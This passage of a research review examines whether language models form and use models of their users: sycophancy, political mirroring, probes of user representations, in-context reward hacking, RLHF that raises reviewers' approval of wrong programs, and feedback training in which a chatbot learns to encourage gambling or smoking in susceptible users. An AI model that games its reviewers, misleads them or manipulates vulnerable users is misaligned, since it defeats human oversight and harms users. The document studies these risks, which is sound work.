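Much of the effect of a long conversation on agreement may come simply from its length, rather than from the model learning what the student wanted to hear. When Jain and colleagues filled the context with conversations unrelated to the student, mostly factual questions and writing tasks, agreement still rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini. And in the two models whose descriptions of the students' personalities they had checked, more accurate descriptions did not go with significantly more agreement.

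The memory profiles had a much larger effect, but the prompt that supplied them also included an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues think this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. A better test would give a model the same instruction with somebody else's profile. If agreement rose just as much, the increase would not come from information about the user.

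Jain and colleagues also tested whether models mirror a user's political opinions. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain a policy on each of ten political topics, once with a student's conversation in the context and once without. The students rated, on a four-point scale, how close each explanation came to their own views. On average, including the conversation made no significant difference to the ratings. But the models also tried to describe each student's politics, and when the student judged the description accurate, including the conversation brought the explanations closer to the student's views. The difference between a model that could not infer any views and one that described them very accurately was about a quarter to half a point.

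So agreement rose even without information about the user, while mirroring rose only when the model had correctly inferred the user's views. Mirroring is the better evidence for step 3 of the argument for leakage (that a system uses what it extracts to predict or influence people beyond the task), because nobody had asked for a political explanation that suited the student. The evidence is still correlational, and the same students rated both the description and the explanations, so a student who rated one generously may have done the same with the other.

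A domain-restricted AI with no concept of politics could not mirror a user's political views, but it could do something similar with technical opinions. If the footbridge engineer had complained in several sessions that colleagues over-design their bridges, an assistant might start to present lighter designs more favourably, and she would have trouble telling whether it had found a good light design or had learned what she liked to read. GPT 5.1's results show that giving a model a user's history doesn't inevitably lead to mirroring. They don't show whether its developers prevented mirroring through training or whether the test was too crude to detect it.

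### What users expect and what they accept

Asking users to be careful about what they write can limit leakage only if they know what their writing reveals. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 240 adults in the United States could judge this. Each participant read four short texts and rated how likely it was that a language model could infer each of eight facts about the writer. The facts were the same eight that Staab and colleagues had used, and a model could infer exactly one of them from each text.

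Participants spotted the right fact 48% of the time. Choosing ratings at random would have given 40%, because two of the five possible ratings counted as a yes. Only 8% of participants were right about all four texts, and 14% missed all four. They were best at noticing clues to location and relationship status, which more than 60% caught, and worst at occupation, which only 21% caught. In one text, the writer mentions turning 30 and says that people then had more respect for being driven around by them, from which a model infers that the writer drives a taxi.

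The participants also gave many false alarms, so they were not simply naive about what models can do. For some facts that the text did not reveal, more than half of them thought a model could infer the answer. They knew that text can reveal such facts but could not tell which ones it revealed. When Wang and colleagues told them the answer and asked them to rewrite the text to hide it, only 28% of the attempts worked.

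The texts came from a synthetic dataset, so participants weren't judging their own writing. People might notice more clues in what they wrote themselves, or they might overlook them because the facts are so familiar. The researchers also told participants from the start that the texts might reveal personal information, a warning that someone asking an AI system for help with a spreadsheet doesn't get.

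Even users who understood the risk might not want to prevent it. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, recruited 18 regular ChatGPT users and ran their exported histories through a program that extracts facts from the messages and draws conclusions about the users. Each participant rated about twelve of these conclusions. Participants chose half of them because they stood out, and the program chose the rest because they were especially sensitive.

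Participants judged 77% of the 215 conclusions to be accurate. Their comfort averaged about 4 on a five-point scale, and they reported more interest than distress. One participant compared the experience to reading a journal. But 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion. Comfort was lowest, averaging 1.7, for conclusions that participants found both intrusive and surprising. Participants seemed to mind the conclusions themselves less than not having seen how the system could have reached them.

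Comfort also depended on who would use the information. Participants' average comfort rating was 3.75 for the AI platform itself, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside services that would act on the conclusions. The study had only 18 participants and used conclusions chosen to be striking or sensitive, so these figures shouldn't be taken as typical of ChatGPT users. They do suggest that many people would happily let an assistant build a user model if it made the assistant more useful. But users judge an inference by what it means for their privacy and convenience, so a reviewer would probably see no harm in an accurate note that she skips the appendices when she is busy.

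In one error, the program mistook a detail in a job description for a fact about the participant, who had pasted the description in while applying for the job. In another, it mistook a different participant's single request for a habit. A system that works from files and messages has to decide whom each detail describes, which is hard without some idea of how people use documents. A domain-restricted AI might often get this wrong. For example, it might conclude that the engineer likes low parapets when the preference was her client's.

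### How much depends on background knowledge

Monteiro and colleagues distinguish memory, which stores what a user has said, from inference, which goes beyond it. Suppose an employee asks a chatbot to draft an email requesting sick leave. She hasn't mentioned her rank, her health or how she gets on with her manager, but a model with general knowledge of workplaces can make plausible guesses about all three. Monteiro and colleagues explain that the message contains little information about such facts, and that outside knowledge makes it possible to infer them. A system without that knowledge would learn almost none of them.

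A domain-restricted AI would still have any technical background knowledge that these inferences require. Building codes set different snow loads and earthquake requirements for different regions, so an assistant that had learned them could work out roughly where a user's bridge would stand from the numbers in her request. If it also knew which codes apply in which country, it could guess where she works. This is similar to inferring Melbourne from a mention of a hook turn, and removing every text about people from the training data would not prevent it.

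To infer a person's age, sex or education from their phrasing, a system has to know how phrasing varies between groups of people. It can't learn this from one user's messages. Messages from many users might let it sort writers into groups with similar habits, but it couldn't tell that one group was older than another unless some of the users mentioned their age.

These studies strongly support step 2, that a model can extract what the input contains, for facts about a single user. That is enough for the simplest grade of human model, a list of facts about one person. A domain-restricted AI could assemble a shorter list, mostly of what users state and what their technical choices imply. How much shorter is unknown, because all of these studies used models that had read about people, and the difference between small and large versions of Llama 2 reflects general ability as well as background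 knowledge.

A shorter list might not be much safer. Most of these studies measured facts that matter for privacy, such as sex, which GPT-4 guessed best. An engineering assistant would probably be very bad at guessing a reviewer's sex, but that would protect her very little. Its notes would already contain her last thirty reviews, which are a much better guide than her sex to whether she checks the calculations.

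## Measurements inside models: whether they represent their user

If the footbridge engineer mentions that she has to leave at five, the assistant's internal numbers will differ slightly from what they would have been otherwise, and an observer who inspected them might work out that she is in a hurry. But the assistant may have stored the remark without using it. A stored remark is not yet a user model, because it doesn't help the assistant predict anything about her until some part of the system uses it.

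A chatbot that guesses a stranger's age from Reddit comments can clearly model a person when asked. It's hard to tell from its outputs alone whether it also does this unasked, because it may never mention what it has inferred. Several research teams have therefore looked for user models inside the network. They all studied chat models trained on ordinary human text, so their findings apply only partly to a domain-restricted AI. Their methods are still relevant, because a developer who claimed that a system had no model of humans would need some way to check.

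### How a linear probe works

At each layer, a language model's activations form a long list of numbers for every token of its input. In a typical model with 8 billion weights, the list has 4,096 entries. A linear probe multiplies each entry by a weight of its own and adds up the results, once for every possible answer:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + b

The h's are the activations, the w's are the probe's weights and b is a constant. The answer with the highest score is the probe's prediction. To train a probe that detects experienced engineers, a researcher runs the model on conversations with users whose experience is known, records the activations, and adjusts the w's and b until the right answer usually scores highest. The model's own weights don't change. The researcher then tests the probe on conversations that weren't used to train it.

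Researchers keep probes simple to limit how much computation the probes themselves can do. A more complex probe might infer the user's experience from traces of her words, and its success would then reveal little about the model. Simple probes can also mislead, as when Karvonen's probe for chess skill did much better than chance even on a network with random weights.

A successful probe shows that researchers can read a property from a model's activations, but the model may not use that property. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. Karvonen used this technique, called steering, with his skill vector.

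The two tests can give different results. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* describes a small experiment on a Llama model with 3 billion weights. Probes could identify the user's age group, and their output changed within a turn or two when a user of a different age took over the conversation. But the model did poorly at acknowledging the user's age or acting on it.

### Probes and word counts

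In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues trained linear probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B, a chat model from Meta. They built a dashboard that displayed the readings during a chat and let people change them. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations in which GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat played users of a given type, such as an older woman, with between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations for each attribute. Probes applied after an added prompt about the user were 94–98% accurate. The probes the team used for steering, applied at the end of the user's message, were 91–96% accurate.

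In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), the independent researcher Garg checked how much of this accuracy, which looks like strong evidence that the model represents its user, was available without the model. Garg trained a classifier on the same conversations using only counts of words, pairs of words, and strings of two to four characters. The classifier had no other knowledge of language and no access to Llama's activations. The second column below shows the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer.

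| Attribute | Guessing | Probe after a prompt about the user | Probe at end of message | Word and character counts | Counts, trained on GPT-3.5's users and tested on Llama's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 96% | 98% | 88% |
| Gender | 50% | 94% | 91% | 92% | 76% |
| Education | 33% | 96% | 93% | 97% | no data |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 97% | 95% | 96% | 90% |

The counts did about as well as the better set of probes and slightly better than the probes used for steering. They were equally accurate (91–98%) on the users' messages alone, so the clues were in what the simulated users wrote, not in the chatbot's replies. Accuracy fell when the training and test conversations came from different language models, so some of the clues were patterns specific to the model that generated the conversation and unrelated to how old or young people write.

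The published accuracies cannot establish that Llama-2-Chat has a user model, nor, as Garg points out, do they show that it lacks one. The attribute was so obvious from the conversations that a network with a detailed model of its user would have scored the same as one that merely passed on the words. Telling them apart would take conversations in which the wording doesn't reveal the attribute but the user gives evidence that takes knowledge or reasoning to interpret, like the hook turn that pointed to Melbourne.

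Garg proposes that researchers report every probe's score alongside two others. The floor is the score that some simple description of the input achieves, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The share of the gap that the probe covers is then:

(probe − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The baseline for the user attributes was already 92–98%, so a probe had little room to improve on it. Other well-known probes pass this test comfortably, so it isn't impossibly strict. One set, trained to detect whether statements comparing two numbers are true, was also 97% accurate at detecting whether Spanish words had been translated correctly into English. A classifier trained on word counts from the same comparisons scored 49% on the translations, no better than guessing.

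### Stereotypes as a test of what the model adds

*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) had already criticised the synthetic conversations. The language models that wrote them had conveyed most users' attributes through stereotypes, so nobody could separate the effects of stereotypes from those of explicit statements.

They built their own 14,000 conversations from fixed templates. A simulated user says hello and, in some conversations, states an age, gender, race or social class. In the others, the user gives no personal details. The user then makes six rounds of requests about food, drinks, hobbies or friends' jokes about the user's character. Each request mentions either a neutral item, such as bread, or one stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup.

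They trained the probes only on the greetings, which don't mention foods such as miso soup. If a probe labels a user "Asian" after a conversation about such foods, the association must come from the language model. This largely answers Garg's objection, because word counts from the greetings would not help to label that conversation.

In Google's Gemma 2 9B, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of the conversations with stereotypically Asian items and in 7.4% of the neutral ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and zero. When a user asked, "What is my race?", the models almost never named the stereotyped group. But the inference still affected Llama's output. After a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, a request for a story about a festival from the user's culture produced one with Korean street food and K-pop.

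Even when users had stated their gender, Llama's probe predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time after requests about hobbies and foods associated with another gender.

These probes also have weaknesses. Neplenbroek and colleagues added an unfinished sentence to the conversation before each reading, "I think the race of this user is" or the equivalent for another attribute. This prompts the model to guess, so it may have formed some of these representations only because of the measurement. In neutral conversations, the probes for Gemma and Llama also tended to drift towards classifying the user as a child, which looks more like an error in the probes than something the models represented about the user.

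Steering the models by adding the probe's weights for the user's stated group brought both their internal representations and their answers back to that group. But when the user had not stated a group, steering towards "no information" mostly failed, and the models' stories and recommendations mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. Developers therefore could not count on this kind of edit to erase an unwanted user model.

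Data curation would remove background knowledge such as the association between miso soup and a group of people, so a domain-restricted AI shouldn't make this inference. It is more likely to share the models' memory for facts that users state. In Llama, the probes still identified the user's stated attribute with over 90% accuracy at the end of the conversation.

### A user vector that researchers can edit

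Studies of template conversations don't show what happens in real ones. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, studied three chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Their method starts from the model's own judgments of its user, whether or not they are correct. After each conversation, they asked the model multiple-choice questions covering 13 user attributes, including demographic ones such as gender and income, as well as mood, intentions, trust in AI and preferred kind of evidence. They repeated the questions with different wording and option orders, then averaged the probabilities the model gave to each answer.

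The next step was to find out how much of the model's internal state it needs to produce those answers. They took the model's activations, h, at the end of the conversation and compressed the 4,096 numbers into a "user vector", v, of only 128:

v = Ah

A second copy of the model received a question about the user but never saw the conversation. Holmov and colleagues expanded the user vector again and added it to the second copy's activations:

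h′ = h + Bv

Here h stands for the second copy's activations. They trained only A and B, to bring the second copy's answers as close as possible to those of the model that had read the conversation. Anything specific to the conversation had to pass through the 128 numbers. If the second copy's answers describe the user as a frustrated student, the vector must have carried whatever led to that description.

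The training and test material consisted of about 58,000 conversations. About 27,000 were real chats from a public collection, and the other 31,000 were prompts written to provoke misbehaviour, which supplied examples of hostile users, who are rare in ordinary chats. The sample is therefore less natural than the paper's phrase "natural conversations" suggests.

To change the model's representation of a user's gender, for example, the researchers averaged the user vectors from conversations in which the model classified the user as a man, did the same for conversations in which it classified the user as a woman, and added the difference between the averages. They counted how often the model's answer about the user changed, and compared this with the effects of similar edits to the uncompressed activations and random edits of the same size.

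| Model | Edit to user vector | Edit to raw activations | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The Llama result is by far the strongest. Part of the vector's advantage over raw activations is unsurprising, because the vector was trained to control answers to exactly this kind of question. The edits were also imprecise. In Llama, an edit aimed at one attribute changed the answers about each of the other twelve 37% of the time on average. Some of these changes may reflect associations the model learned in training, such as the one between income and education, but they mean that the vector doesn't store each attribute separately.

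Linear probes could read the model's answers from the user vector almost as well as from all 4,096 activations. Holmov and colleagues compared these readings with readings from random vectors but not with word counts, so Garg's objection applies to the probe readings. The edits are better evidence because they changed what the model did while the text stayed the same. The multiple-choice format complicates the results because it makes a model choose an income level even if it would never otherwise have inferred the user's income. About a quarter of the individual answers differed from the model's most common answer to the same question, so some of these beliefs depended on how the researchers asked.

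Edits to the vector had effects beyond those questions. In the paper's examples, one edit changed the hero of a story and another changed a film recommendation. Holmov and colleagues also found that a model's estimate of its user's intentions affects whether it refuses a request. At least for chat models, which developers train to take the user into account, these findings support step 3 of the argument for leakage, that a system uses what it extracts beyond the task.

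A further experiment gives reason for caution about probes trained on templates. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on prompts that began with a plain statement, such as "I don't have much money", followed by an unrelated task. They measured performance with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and here gives rare answers as much weight as common ones. In Llama, the probes scored 0.99 on similar prompts and 0.43 on natural conversations, where guessing would score about 0.34. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on natural conversations and 0.72 on the prompts with plain statements. A model may therefore represent a fact the user states quite differently from one it gathers over several messages. This limits what we can conclude about real chats from the probes trained on greetings, although those probes did detect the effect of stereotyped items in the templates.

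An auditor could easily make the same mistake with an engineering assistant. A probe trained on sessions in which reviewers say they never check calculations might be almost perfect on similar sessions, but useless when the assistant has to infer this habit from the reviewers' verdicts. The auditor would care about the latter sessions, since few reviewers say that they don't check.

### What a model's behaviour implies about its user

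Researchers can infer what a model believes about its user from how it behaves, without asking it directly. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a study from the research lab Transluce, call a belief inferred this way a revealed belief. If a user who has mentioned the Eiffel Tower asks for the exchange rate with the dollar and the model replies in euros, the reply reveals a belief about where the user lives. The researchers gave a model follow-up requests like this, had another language model judge what each reply assumed about the user, and combined the judgements.

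Using a follow-up request to reveal what a model believes about its user was hard in real conversations, because the request itself can create the belief. When the researchers asked the smaller of their two Llama models to write a story about the user in the third person, the main character was nearly always female. Asking for a biographical summary or an obituary worked, but only for gender and only in the smaller model.

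The Transluce team used a method from Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) to read beliefs from activations. The method trains a language model to answer ordinary-language questions about another model's activations. This "decoder" starts as a copy of the model under study and trains on tens of thousands of examples in which that model's behaviour matched a known fact about a simulated user. Unlike a probe, it can attempt questions about attributes that were not in its training examples.

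On real conversations with the smaller model, the decoder's answer matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time. Because the model is often wrong about its users, a probe trained on their actual attributes has the wrong labels for detecting what the model believes. In the larger model, with 70 billion weights, the decoder was right about gender 47% of the time, while asking the model worked only 26% or 6% of the time, depending on the form of the question. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable, though this is based on only two models. A later decoder, in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), also reveals user attributes, as well as things that models fail to report about themselves, such as having used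 a hint.

The Transluce study also gives a particularly clear example of how a decoder can identify a model's beliefs without providing a way to control its behaviour. One version of the decoder read activations from a single middle layer, and another read them from every layer. They identified the model's beliefs about equally well. The researchers then adjusted the activations until each decoder reported a different belief, for example that the user was a man instead of a woman. The model's behaviour changed to match when they used the version that read every layer, but stayed much the same when they used the single-layer version. An auditor who had only the single-layer readings could not have known that they were a poor guide to the effects of an edit.

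### Auditing a domain-restricted AI

Most of these tools rely on the model under study having learned about people. Holmov and colleagues need it to answer questions about its user, and the Transluce decoder has to learn what words like "religion" mean from the model it copies. A system trained only on mechanics could not sensibly finish a sentence about its user's race. An auditor could not borrow a user vector from an ordinary chat model either. Holmov and colleagues found that their three models arrange users similarly, so a belief moved from one model to another took effect in slightly over half of cases, compared with 30% for a random conversion. But those models had all learned from human text, and nothing suggests that a domain-restricted AI would arrange its users the same way.

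Linear probes would still work, because the auditor can supply the labels. Revealed beliefs would also work if the follow-up requests were technical. An auditor might recruit equal numbers of reviewers known to check calculations and reviewers known to judge by presentation. Each would review equal numbers of neat but flawed designs and untidy but sound ones. Those who check calculations would accept the sound designs, and those who judge by presentation would accept the neat ones. Both groups would approve about half, so counting approvals would not distinguish them. If a linear probe could still tell them apart from the assistant's activations, the assistant had probably related the verdicts to the designs rather than merely storing a list of verdicts.

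The auditor could then edit the activations so that a careful reviewer looked to the assistant like one who judges by presentation, and ask for another design. If the assistant then spent more effort on the layout and less on the checks, that would be good evidence that a model of the user affects its work. Such an audit could show that a system has a model of humans even if it has no words for people.

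Showing that a model does not represent its user would be much harder, partly because the auditor has to guess which property to look for. Garg reanalysed a network trained only on the moves of random games of Othello, in which captured discs change colour. Linear probes for whether each square was black, white or empty were 74% accurate, worse than the 80% achieved by a baseline that used who had placed each disc and ignored captures. But when the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player about to move, the probes were 99% accurate, against a baseline of 81%. The network did represent the board, but in terms that the first set of labels missed. Similarly, an assistant might not represent whether a reviewer is careful, but represent very well how far the reviewer's verdicts differ from the assistant's own assessment of a design.

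A low probe score can also mean that the input contained little evidence. Garg trained small transformers on numbers alone to combine the results of several imaginary studies of the same effect. To do this well, they had to infer how much the true effect varied from study to study, which they were never given. On one set of data, a probe explained 64% of the differences in this hidden figure, out of a possible 76%. On a noisier set, it explained only 34%, out of a possible 40%. The networks had captured roughly the same share of the available information both times. A probe that finds no trace of a reviewer's habits after three verdicts might therefore still find one after three hundred.

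These small transformers inferred a hidden property from the numbers in their context, although they had seen no human text. Garg gave them a task that required this inference, and an engineering assistant's training might include no similar task. But if predicting a reviewer's next verdict helped the assistant with its work, the experiment suggests that it would not need knowledge of people to represent how consistent her verdicts are.

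An auditor could reduce some of these doubts by first trying the method on a system known to have a user model. A developer could train a second copy of the assistant to predict reviewers' verdicts, then check that the probes and edits detect the copy's model of the reviewers after a given number of reviews. If the same tools found nothing in the original assistant, the developer could reasonably claim that it had formed no comparable model of those reviewers in sessions of that length. The claim would cover only the traits the auditor tested. The developer would also have to repeat the tests whenever the assistant received a longer memory or further training on feedback, since either could give it enough evidence to form such a model.

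## Experiments on feedback: learning what a reviewer will accept

When the footbridge engineer rejects a design, her verdict can stay in the assistant's context, or the developer can use it, together with thousands of others, to change the weights. A verdict in the context is evidence about her in particular, and the developer can delete it. Training on verdicts teaches the assistant what reviewers tend to approve, affects what it does for every user, and is much harder to undo.

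Experiments on both kinds of feedback test step 3 of the argument for leakage, the claim that a system uses what it learns about people to predict or influence them beyond the task. Almost all of these experiments used models that had learned from ordinary human text, and several used a language model in place of a human reviewer.

### Rewriting an essay for a judge

Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score was supposed to measure. It usually happens during training. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) looked for in-context reward hacking, which happens within a single conversation, while the model's weights stay fixed.

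The researchers started with 23 personal essays written for college applications. One copy of a language model, the judge, graded an essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail and style, gave it an overall score, and suggested improvements. A second copy, the author, rewrote the essay using the judge's comments and scores. The judge then graded the new version, and the process ran for five rounds. To find out whether the essays were really improving, the researchers hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to grade them by the same criteria. Three people graded each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same series.

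When GPT-3.5 played both roles, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. After that, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human scores were rising again by the later versions.

The team also had another copy of GPT-3.5 grade each version without the preceding conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The rewritten essays therefore got inflated scores only from a judge that had the conversation in its context, perhaps because the conversation showed that the author had followed the judge's advice. This is better evidence that a judge's standards can drift during a conversation than that the author had learned what the judge liked.

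Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds each copy could see. The judge's scores diverged from the human scores when both copies saw the same number of rounds, more so with three rounds than with one. When one copy saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both copies to misread the criteria in the same way. But each setting had only 23 essays, so a real gap could have gone undetected.

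A human reviewer doesn't share a neural network with her assistant, so she is less likely to make the same mistakes. But their history may affect her judgment. If she has commented on four drafts of a footbridge design and the fifth follows all her comments, she may be more lenient than a colleague who sees only the fifth. The assistant could benefit from this without knowing anything about her, because she asked it to follow her comments.

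Pan and colleagues describe a related experiment by another team, in which a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to increase engagement and the tweets also became more toxic. The readers were simulated, and the model had presumably learned from human text what makes people react to a tweet.

In other cases, the score doesn't depend on anyone's taste. *COBALT* (2026) studies in-context reward hacking in programming, where the feedback comes from test cases that are sometimes wrong. The model can't change the tests, so it can pass a wrong one only by breaking a correct program. A domain-restricted AI could make the same mistake, because it would need to know only how to program and which tests had failed.

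### Preferences inferred from edits

An edit usually reveals more than a rejection because it shows what the user wanted instead. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, built a writing assistant that learns from edits without changing its weights. They call the general framework PRELUDE and their method CIPHER. It works as follows:

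1. The assistant writes a draft, and the user edits it.
2. If the user changed very little, the assistant keeps the description of her preferences that it used for the draft. Otherwise, it asks a language model which preference would best explain the changes.
3. It saves the resulting description, such as "bullet points, brief", with a list of numbers that represents the document's content.
4. When a new document arrives, it finds the most similar earlier documents, merges their descriptions if there are several, and puts the result in its prompt.

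The user model is a file of short descriptions that the user can read and correct. Gao and colleagues tested the method on summaries and emails, with GPT-4 as both the assistant and the user. The simulated user had a different hidden preference for each kind of document. For example, one preference was for news stories retold for young children, and another was for encyclopaedia pages turned into bullet points. The assistant was not told where a document came from or that its source determined the preference.

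The table shows the total editing over 200 documents, measured by the number of tokens the user inserted, deleted or replaced. Where the researchers tried several versions of an approach, the table gives the best result for each task.

| What the assistant used | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One inferred preference for all documents | 57,915 | 24,562 |
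| Earlier edits to similar documents | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| Saved descriptions (CIPHER) | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| The user's true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by just under a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. These totals include the early documents, written before CIPHER had learned much. Using a single preference for all documents made the summaries worse than using no user model, probably because the assistant applied the preference to documents it didn't fit.

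For emails, putting the earlier edits in the prompt hardly helped, even though CIPHER inferred its descriptions from the same edits. GPT-4 had to put the preference into words in a separate step, which is where its knowledge of people and their writing matters most. A domain-restricted AI might record that a paragraph had changed length, but it couldn't recognise that the new version was warmer.

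Using GPT-4 on both sides probably made the task easier, since the assistant was guessing preferences that another copy of the same model had applied. Gao and colleagues also ran a small test in which three people edited summaries. On average, they left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with the true preference. But the researchers told these people which preference to apply. Real users contradict themselves and change their minds, which would make their edits harder to interpret.

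The ordinary and most favourable explanation for this kind of learning is that it helps an assistant do what its user wants. If the engineer always moves the deflection figures from an appendix to the first page, an assistant that learns to put them there saves her time and misleads nobody. Kumar and Garrabrant worry about cases where her approval is also supposed to be a safety check. Suppose she regularly deletes the section on vibration because her clients never read it. An assistant might infer that she prefers shorter reports and leave the section out. She would be pleased with the next report but less likely to notice a vibration problem in the bridge.

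A reviewer's edits look the same whether they reflect a taste or a blind spot. The assistant could treat both as preferences, which would make the review less reliable even if the assistant didn't intend to deceive anyone. A developer could reduce this risk by letting the assistant adapt how it presents a report but not which checks the report contains, although the boundary would sometimes be hard to draw.

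Feedback from users can contain information that a general-purpose judge misses. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares answers that a model revised with and without the user's feedback. Revisions made without feedback fixed the user's problem less often, but a model judge preferred them on naturally occurring conversations. On synthetic conversations, its preference depended on the size of the model that made the revisions. A model judge may therefore be a poor substitute for a particular user, which is another reason to be cautious about the essay experiment and others like it.

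Written comments should also teach a model more than verdicts alone, because they can carry more information, but the evidence from human reviewers is weak. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), experts chose the best of several answers and rated how much more work it needed. They said no more work was needed for 52% of the chosen answers that had been revised using written critiques, compared with 41% of those revised using votes and 42% of those left unrevised. The association between the type of answer and its rating was not statistically significant.

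### Training on approval

Developers usually train a model on approval with reinforcement learning. The model produces many outputs, the developer scores them, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The model doesn't need to understand why an output scored well.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot whose users could mark a message with a "Love Reaction". The developers used these reactions as one of several training objectives. Messages that had received the reaction often contained phrases like "bye, sending love!", and the trained model began to overuse such phrases. The share of its responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% when the reactions were given moderate weight in training, and to 2.8% when they were given heavy weight. A correlation between a phrase and a score was enough to cause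 this, although the model had already learned the phrase from people.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how such training affects human reviewers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually collect human judgements of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those judgements, and use its predictions as the score.

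For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train such a predictor, so they first studied how their reviewers worked. The reviewers typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program and avoided complicated inputs. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests that came with each problem. This score correlated at 0.59 with the reviewers' judgements, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between reviewers.

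Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering then had ten minutes to judge each program. Their approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for programs written after the training than for those written before it, but hardly any more of the programs were correct. The share of programs they judged wrongly rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. According to Wen and colleagues, the trained model's programs were harder to read, contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for, and sometimes passed all the students' tests despite being wrong.

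The researchers, rather than the model, studied the reviewers' habits, which affected the model only through a number it received. A model trained only on code could have learned to write the same programs from the same number. If its result holds, the programming experiment is therefore more worrying than the essay experiment for a domain-restricted AI.

A replication has already failed to reproduce the paper's other main result. For that result, Wen and colleagues trained models to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and to argue for their choice. Reviewers had three minutes for each answer, and the share of wrong answers they approved rose after training from 41% to 65% with one scoring model and from 47% to 70% with another.

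Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training program had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The scoring models were not given the stories at all. The model therefore usually had no way to find the right answer, and the scoring models had no way to recognise it, so training could reward almost nothing except a convincing argument.

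When Chandna and colleagues gave both sides the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. With the newer model and the shortened stories, accuracy barely rose above chance, but there was no reward hacking either. The original result seems to have depended partly on the model as well as on the missing text. Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had deliberately limited the information to reflect realistic human evaluation, though their paper did not mention this.

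Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three experiments, and they did so without human reviewers. They did not retrain the programming model, but found that its training had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense programs that people found hard to read. The size of the effect on reviewers remains uncertain until somebody repeats the programming experiment without these restrictions.

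The failed replication suggests that a system is more likely to learn to please its reviewers when it can't work out the right answer, or when the score can't distinguish right from wrong. It may then learn to look right. When it can work out the answer and the score rewards correctness, being right is a good way to earn approval. An engineering assistant could well learn to be right about an ordinary beam, which it can calculate and its reviewer can check, but to look right about an unusual joint that would take months of testing to assess.

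### Finding the susceptible users

Training on approval can also teach a model to treat users differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, on ratings from simulated users. A separate copy of the same model played most of these users and scored each reply from 1 to 10. To imitate the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in real products, the researchers used the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones, then repeated the process over several rounds of new conversations.

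In one setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about problems such as gambling or smoking. The researchers made some users susceptible, so that they rated the chatbot highly when it encouraged the harmful habit. The others rated good advice highly. Each conversation began with notes about the user, and the notes about susceptible users implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their habits while still giving the others appropriate advice.

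A simple calculation shows why the notes matter so much when susceptible users are rare. Let q be the probability that a user is susceptible, given everything in the context. If encouraging a susceptible user raises the rating by a, and encouraging anyone else lowers it by b, encouragement pays on average only when:

q × a > (1 − q) × b

If a and b are equal, q must be above one half. When 2% of users are susceptible, the odds that a user is susceptible start at 1 to 49, so a clue must be more than 49 times as common among susceptible users as among others to make encouragement worthwhile. When half of users are susceptible, even a weak clue can be enough.

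In a follow-up experiment, half of the users were susceptible. The researchers also changed the clues, partly because they worried that a word like "gullible" was too obvious.

| Difference between susceptible users and others | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Clear hints in the user's message, with no notes | It learned the harmful behaviour faster than with notes about gullibility |
| Faint hints in the user's message, with no notes | It had trouble telling users apart after one turn, but not after two |
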